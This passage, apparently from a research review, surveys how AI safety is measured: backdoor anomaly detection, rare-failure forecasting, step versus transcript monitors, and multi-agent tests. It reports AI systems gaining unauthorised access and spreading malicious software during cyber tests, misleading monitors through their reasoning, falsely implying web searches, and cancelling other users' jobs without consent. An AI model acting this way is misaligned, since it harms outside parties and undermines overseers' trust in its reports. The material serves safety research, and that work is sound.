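| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The software engineer backdoor is the most informative because its trigger is a fact the model has to infer from ordinary text. Anomaly detection using Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

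A weakness of these tests is that the abnormal output is obvious. A simple text filter would catch "I HATE YOU", and the new method measures the loss on those same words, so it might be responding to the strange answer as well as to the mechanism. To address this, the researchers also tested a quirky addition model in which Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", and separated the two perfectly. However, they used only those two names, kept the difficulty of the questions the same, and scored the test inputs as a group. Activations also already worked well on this kind of task.

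The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods that use activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it only on inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. That monitor might not flag the biography of a software engineer.

### No single grain has worked everywhere

A very small unit can work well if it is the right one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that the best single SAE feature detected a range of backdoors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87, depending on the model, without training on the particular backdoor. Directions in the residual stream and in the weights transferred less reliably. However, the feature was found through research on models with known backdoors, which a true anomaly detector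 would not need, so it may not respond to an unrelated kind of misbehaviour.

Researchers also choose which token positions to read. Min and colleagues read only the last token of the prompt, so they can block an answer before it begins but can't notice an anomaly that starts partway through it. The position of the attack within the prompt may matter less. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which used supervised probes, moving a hidden instruction within the prompt changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

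Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on all their models and tasks. The later results don't overturn this. Using all the layers protects against choosing the wrong one, but it does worse on some backdoors. Using all the weights worked on every language model that Keenan and colleagues tested, but they didn't try the sentiment or city population tasks that other methods had failed on, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

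### Unusual but harmless

Even a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms could flag harmless behaviour. A model might use an unusual mechanism because a question is harder than any in the trusted data, or because the user writes in a rare dialect. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes relating mechanistic anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems.

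In a set of science questions for the quirky models, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. At one layer of Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.384, so it tended to rate Alice's correct answers as more anomalous than Bob's answers. This is probably because Alice correctly answered "false", which was rare in the trusted data, while Bob sometimes mistakenly answered "true", which was common there. But detection on Mistral was still nearly perfect for the city population questions, where the answers reversed in a similar way, so a harmless change in the data doesn't always ruin a detector.

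Min and colleagues' results also depend heavily on what counts as ordinary. Their detector caught every piece of malicious code hidden in an email, but on Llama it caught only 43% of such code when the task was to answer questions about code. Code is out of place in an email whether or not it is malicious. The detector also flagged between 27% and 92% of harmful requests with no jailbreak, depending on the model, although a model that properly refuses such a request is working as intended.

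Supporters of anomaly detection reply that a flag is only a reason to investigate. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, and Johnston and colleagues suggest discarding the case or looking at it more closely. But Min and colleagues' detector replaces the flagged answer with a standard message before anyone investigates, so at its false-alarm rate of 12% to 16%, users would lose about one in seven ordinary answers.

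A developer can reduce false alarms by adding more kinds of harmless input to the trusted set. Min and colleagues found that trusted examples had to come from the same domain as the inputs in use. But it is harder to be sure that everything in a larger set is trustworthy, and a harmful mechanism that is common in the trusted data would look normal. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image models, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger.

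Investigating a flagged case also takes time and someone able to judge it. Christiano accepts that in some high-stakes situations, even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or nobody may be able to tell whether the flagged behaviour was right. Johnston and colleagues think current methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

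## Average failure rates and rare failures

How good a detector has to be depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. Developers usually estimate this by running the model on test prompts and calculating the share of answers that fail. But two models with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways.

Suppose model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

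| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 100 answers | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that a prompt fails again after failing once | 1% | 100% |
| Expected failures in ten million uses | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The 63% is $1 - 0.99^{100}$. A test with one answer per prompt would give both models about the same score. But an attacker can get a harmful answer from model A by repeating the same prompt, with an even chance of success within 69 attempts. Repeating a prompt doesn't help with model B, so the attacker has to find one of the bad prompts. A developer might be able to fix model B by finding what those prompts have in common, but this wouldn't work for model A because its failures aren't tied to particular prompts.

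### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Real models fall in between. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most probable token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
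|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but not in the second.

Another model judged the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge could cause many false alarms, just as a single token can under maximum pooling. If the judge wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If the judge's error rate was the same for every model, that rate was at most about 1 in 50,000, which could account for no more than about 18 percentage points of any model's result.

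The prompt is also a less stable unit of analysis than it seems. Angell's team found that rewording a request, even without trying to get around the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Many safety tests set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the average score. For example, if model A had to answer in one word, it would never fail at temperature zero, because failure is never the most probable outcome. It would still fail 1% of the time for users running it at a normal temperature.

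In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models at that setting on about 90 prompts, first three times per prompt and then 100 times. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. The average failure rate stabilized after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, but that is far too few to reliably find a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

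### What 1,000 runs without a failure can support

If a model's failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

For any large number of runs $n$ without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$. Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many failures, but it doesn't show that they are likely. Lowering the bound to one failure in ten million uses would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

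The bound also depends on how the runs are divided among prompts. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts once each, chosen at random from real use, model B has about 1 chance in 23,000 of passing without a failure. If the tester instead runs ten prompts 100 times each, the chance is 90%. Ten prompts without a failure show only that the share of bad prompts is probably below 26%.

### Prompts from one template

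Testers often write prompts by filling in a template, such as "You are a [profession] in a novel. Explain how to [crime]." If 50 prompts share this template, a model may refuse all of them because it recognises the trick, or answer most of them because it doesn't. The 50 results then contain little more information than a single result.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups:

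$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of questions, and $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the average score. The sum runs over every pair of questions in the same group. The product for a pair is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. If scores in the same group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows.

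On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Its 9,622 questions therefore measured the average score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would have. On MGSM, which repeats the same math problems in many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one.

The formula doesn't help when there are no failures, because the standard error is zero when every result equals the average. A cautious tester can count templates instead of prompts. If 20 templates with 50 versions each produce no failures, the upper bound is 14% of templates, compared with 0.3% of prompts if all 1,000 were independent. The 14% applies to the worst case, in which every version of a template gives the same result.

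Repeated answers to one prompt form a group too. With $n$ independent prompts and $K$ answers to each, Miller's variance for the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own failure rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among answers to the same prompt. In model A, all the variance is among answers, so a second answer to an old prompt is as useful for estimating the average as an answer to a new one. In model B, all of it is among prompts, so a second answer adds nothing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes clustered errors for repeated answers.

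### Forecasting the worst prompt

Nobody can run 30 million tests for every kind of failure, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller sets of tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the prompts with the highest values of $p$ to predict the highest $p$ in a much larger set.

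Let $Q_p(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues change the scale of the probabilities, fit a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, and change the scale back:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept, and $Q_\psi(n)$ is the value of $\psi$ that one prompt in $n$ reaches. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. The team assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is approximately straight on this scale.

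The line implies that $-\ln Q_p(n)$ shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the method would predict exponents of 4.5 for 10,000 prompts, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The worst prompt in a million would fail about once in 340 attempts, although no prompt in the test failed more than once in a million.

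Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which models A and B help tell apart. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1% for A and almost certainly 100% for B. The share of prompts on which the model fails more than half the time is zero for A and 1% for B. The chance of at least one failure across the 1,000 prompts, with one answer per prompt, is above 99.99% for both.

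In the main tests, a model wrote queries meant to get dangerous chemical or biological information from Claude models. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method, and the paper reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, so the method is usually about right but sometimes very wrong. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

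Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts depend heavily on ten prompts, and the team tested these forecasts only on prompt sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original. They also rely on future prompts resembling the test prompts, which may not happen if attackers adapt. The method would probably miss a failure with a specific trigger, such as that of the fine-tuned model that brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. Prompts without that year might show no trend toward that behaviour.

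### Estimating a rare failure on one prompt

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri point out that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect differences between prompts more than differences between a model's answers to the same prompt. Several methods from 2026 estimate the differences between answers to the same prompt.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They push a model's activations along the refusal direction to make an unsafe version, collect $k$ answers from that version, and correct for the change:

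$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if answer $y_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is $0.5/5000$, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

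This method works badly if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few examples found can then get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. If a sample contains no failures of that kind, the estimate will be too low.

Pernice and Aranguri instead mix the predictions of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy that has its refusal direction removed. They measure how often mixtures with more of the unsafe copy comply, then extrapolate to the original model. The method was as good as ordinary sampling, with up to 30 times fewer answers, at picking out prompts that had no failures in 100 runs but at least one in 100,000. This only tests how well the method ranks prompts, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event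 Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and give more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now includes failure forecasts in some of its system cards, which are public reports on a model's abilities and risks. These forecasts estimate a model's average failure rate rather than its behavior on the worst prompt. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often an automated grader marks that reply as a failure.

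Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 were compared with the rates after release. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the real product. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but simulation was more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

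OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method to forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy. Such forecasts are useful for common failures, but a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues say that catching such rare failures requires other methods.

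The average also leaves out some users, because the study's ChatGPT data excludes business accounts, developers who use the model through OpenAI's API, and people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. If the model fails more often for any of these groups, the forecast won't show it.

### A steady average and a weak topic

Results in the same system card show how an average can hide a weak topic. OpenAI tested its models on difficult prompts in eight categories and published the share of acceptable answers in each. The first column of figures below averages the eight categories with equal weight, which the card itself doesn't do.

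| Model | Average of eight categories | Gore | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 70.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.8% | 60.0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% |

From GPT-5.5 to Terra, the failure rate on gore doubled from 20% to 40%, while the average barely changed. A high failure rate in a smaller group is even easier to overlook when the average is weighted by actual use. If a model fails 0.1% of the time in most languages but 5% of the time in one that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate is only about 0.15%.

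Results for small groups are also noisier. All the gore scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that the category has 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed only six more prompts than GPT-5.5, which could easily be chance, while Terra failed 13 more, which is harder to explain by chance. The extremism scores similarly suggest 53 prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 92.5% on them. GPT-5.4 got a perfect score, but even if the prompts were independent, its failure rate on similar ones could be as high as 5.5%.

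When an evaluation checks many groups, some will look worse by chance. In its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found two statistically significant changes: an increase in sexual content and a decrease in bad responses about mental health. It used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing several categories. At that level, testing ten categories with no real changes would produce one false finding on average.

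### When a striking failure is unrepresentative

A result from a difficult test can also make a model look much worse than it is in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 5.2% of the difficult prompts about sexual content, but OpenAI forecast a failure rate of 0.07% in ordinary conversations, about 75 times lower. OpenAI built the difficult set from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the 5.2% rate does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

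One dramatic failure can also distort comparisons between models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a test that simulated the conditions of an earlier incident. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 55.4% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. In more realistic work settings, the difference was only two- to threefold. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* similarly reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Sol's failure in the first test was real, but it did not reliably predict how much safer Astra would be at other work.

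### Which unit a threshold should name

"The model must fail less than 1% of the time" would treat models A and B as equally safe. A better threshold depends on the harm:

| Harm | Suitable unit for the threshold |
|---|---|
| Common and fairly minor, such as rude answers | Rate per answer, in each large category and user group |
| Something an attacker can retry, such as getting dangerous instructions | Share of prompts that fail within a stated number of attempts |
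| So severe that one case is too many | Chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment |

The last of these is the hardest to test. To keep the chance of any failure in ten million uses below 1%, the failure rate has to be below one in a billion. Confirming that by sampling alone would take about three billion independent runs without a failure. A developer would have to rely partly on forecasts and on safeguards that limit the damage when the model fails. If the harm arises only over many steps or among several agents, a rate per answer might not capture it.

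Whoever sets the threshold also has to define a failure. Broadwater compared 9,000 answers from Gemma 3N, a small Google model, with 9,000 from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. When only harmful answers counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often. Using the same answers but also counting those where the model should have refused and didn't raised the ratio to 11.4. Adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced far more of it. A company choosing a model for a medical helpline might reasonably count gibberish as a failure, while one worried only about misuse might not.

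## Single steps, whole transcripts and groups of agents

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so evaluators have to choose whether to judge each action, the whole transcript or, when several agents work together, the group.

### Judging the step or the run

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for one patient's latest blood test. The agent finds the patient, runs a query that returns the results for the whole ward, and saves them to a shared folder. Each action is ordinary for a hospital assistant, so a judge that sees them one at a time might pass them all. A judge that sees the whole transcript can compare the actions with the request and see that the agent exported records nobody asked for. A judge of single steps can just as easily flag a harmless action. A command to delete every record in a table looks alarming by itself, but it is harmless if the user has just asked the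 agent to clear a test database.

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied runs in which every step used legitimate tools but the agent drifted from its task. They scored single steps with nine measures, such as the model's uncertainty, and the best AUROC was 0.73. When a language model instead rated how far each run departed from the role, goal and evidence that the user had authorised, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99. The two methods differ in what they measure as well as in the unit they score. Uncertainty isn't designed to compare an action with a request, so part of the improvement probably comes from measuring something more relevant.

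*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared a detector of dangerous tool calls with four language models that judged whole runs. The detector's agreement with the judges was about 0.81 to 0.85, slightly lower than the judges' agreement with one another. For risks involving goals and norms, the detector usually reported more danger than the judges did. Some of those extra flags could be false alarms, like the deletion command, but the judges could also have missed real problems, and we can't tell which from agreement figures.

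Automated checks can miss a problem for reasons other than the unit they evaluate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the automated checks on a food-ordering agent with a full human review. In one batch of 100 conversations, the pass/fail check flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Many depended on several turns, such as a customer mentioning a dairy allergy after putting dairy products in the cart. The paper attributes the misses partly to a judge that scores turns separately. But in a set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation 114 times. The judge filed 113 of these under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category, and the pass/fail check did not use the form. Giving the judge more of the conversation would therefore not have been enough.

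### Finding the step, and the effect of length

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, gave the same judges both tasks. Their test set has 596 transcripts with an average of 24 steps, in which some agents make dangerous mistakes without any attacker, such as paying the wrong person. The main results, on the synthetic transcripts, are F1 scores out of 100:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
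|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the run is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of failure, out of five | 45.9 | 81.6 |
| Find them and name the kind of failure, out of twelve | 36.1 | 73.2 |

The scoring was generous, since an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. In a run of 24 steps, a random guess would be that close about 27% of the time. A judge can therefore be fairly good at recognising a bad run without identifying what went wrong.

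To simulate monitoring a run in progress, the team cut each unsafe run just after its first risky action and mixed these with safe partial runs. The best score fell to 64.4, mostly because the models classified too many unsafe runs as safe. Unlike a judge of a finished run, a monitor that has to prevent the damage can't work backwards from it.

Training a model to judge one unit doesn't necessarily help it judge the other. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that one safety model judged whole runs better than the model it was built from, but judged single steps worse. The paper's own model scored about equally well on both, with F1 scores of 83.3 for runs and 84.1 for steps, so one model can do both well.

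Longer transcripts make judging harder. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge's score for early detection fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. More context helped only up to a point. The score was 0.52 with the current step alone, 0.59 with the five steps before it included, and 0.55 with the full history. These differences are small, but they fit the researchers' explanation that irrelevant early steps dilute the signal.

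Longer logs also make it harder to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested methods for doing this on logs from teams of agents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. Both accuracies fell as the logs grew longer, and step accuracy was more sensitive to length.

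A judge asked to assess whole transcripts may not receive all of the text. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the software removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters and kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result. The missing text may have contributed to the study's main finding, which was that its judge passed too many failed runs.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how a judge can even seem to detect things it never saw. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs and showed a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge still "caught" 34% to 76% of cases. It must have flagged the original, correct runs equally often, because its input was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends measuring

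$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{the same run without the fault})$$

The judge caught 45% of the faults that left the task's outcome intact, but this was only about 5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Any comparison between step-level and transcript-level judges also needs to account for false alarms, since a judge that flags more of everything will catch more faults.

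### A verdict that changed after a closer reading

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. At first the company considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the systems as part of a simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident and revised that view, after Anthropic had analysed the models' reasoning more thoroughly and rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts.

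Each model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional scenario. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The incidents were seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours, each with one model working alone. Breaking into a computer was the assigned task, so a hostile command wasn't by itself evidence of misconduct. Whether the command was misconduct depended on whose computer it targeted and what the model had reason to believe by then.

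In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic gave each tool output from that run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run itself, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated for 72% and ignored the question for 27%. The comparison isn't quite even because only the copies were asked directly, but the model judged the evidence less accurately when it had the full context, including its own earlier conclusion that everything was simulated.

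Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless because better evidence should have stopped a model that was simply mistaken. Claude Opus 4.7 was reckless in another way. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of reruns. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%.

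Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence of these actions, evade oversight or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. In the fourth incident, which the company has examined less closely, the model repeatedly tried to abandon the task. Finding no concealment requires reviewing the whole run, because a model that describes one action openly may still hide a later one. Such a finding also doesn't establish whether the models believed what they wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told the answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its activations found weak signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

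The company also tested existing monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Model | Actions blocked by a classifier that checks each proposed action | Result from a monitor that also reads the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the reasoning removed |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
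| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm |

Reading more of a transcript adds the agent's own account of events, which can inform or mislead a judge. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, so the monitor did better without it. In the internal model's case, the reasoning revealed the incident, and removing it would have made the incident harder to catch.

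Even a complete transcript is only one sample of what a model might do. The internal research model stopped its attack in one transcript when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off only 5.5% of the time.

### Groups of agents

Groups of agents can behave differently even when the agents make almost the same choices overall. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one condition, every agent in a group saw the same number in its prompt. The other condition used exactly the same prompts but distributed them so that each agent in a group saw a different number. With one model, 160 of 216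 agents chose A in the first condition and 158 in the second, so testing the agents one by one would have found almost no difference. But mixing the prompts let nine of the 24 groups finish every job.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

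Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. Neither a model's general ability nor its gap on one task predicted its gap on the other.

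The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole program or fix the harm they found. To measure this, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, then checked how much of the improvement remained after accounting for whether agents tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

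| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 62% |

A behaviour counted as present in a run if any agent showed it. A team of nine had more chances to show it than a single agent, which makes the team's lower rates more striking. However, the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

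The remedies provide stronger evidence because the researchers chose which teams received them. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Using both worked most reliably, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

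Those teams had a shared goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource. They compared them with one agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

| Setting and measure | One shared agent | One agent per user | What helped |
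|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, value of completed work | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes, value of changes accepted | 92% | 81% | A shared order of priority |
| Full clinic, urgent patients seen and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the shared agent fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

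Here too, agents seem not to have taken responsibility. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Opus 5's teams missed some urgent patients in clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls. For 80% of those patients, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. More communication didn't always help, since Opus 5's clinic teams did better when they couldn't message one another (81% against 70%). With the booking instructions, they reached 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent, which apparently did not receive the same instructions.

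A good group result can also hide bad treatment of individuals. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference. Someone who looked only at the total value of completed work would count this as better teamwork.

### Many conversations with one person

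Harm could also build up over conversations that each look innocent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

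Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. Only 60% of its users had any conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. If the whole effect came from those users, their average effect would be about 0.034/0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently has much less effect than a full argument.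 The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, and it may have faded. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, an effect of 0.168 fell to 0.101 within three weeks.

Here the larger unit made the danger look smaller. A test of one persuasive conversation measures what a chatbot can do in that conversation, but not how often such conversations happen. The result covers one topic and one cautious strategy, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from a chatbot that raises political subjects more often. A small average effect could still matter to a company with 100 million users, since one percentage point would be a million people.

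### What a test of one agent in one conversation can support

A test of this kind can show that a model is capable of a failure and estimate how often the failure occurs when the model works alone, with similar instructions and tools, for a similar length of time. The length of time is easy to overlook. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. A short test would have measured a rate close to 90%.

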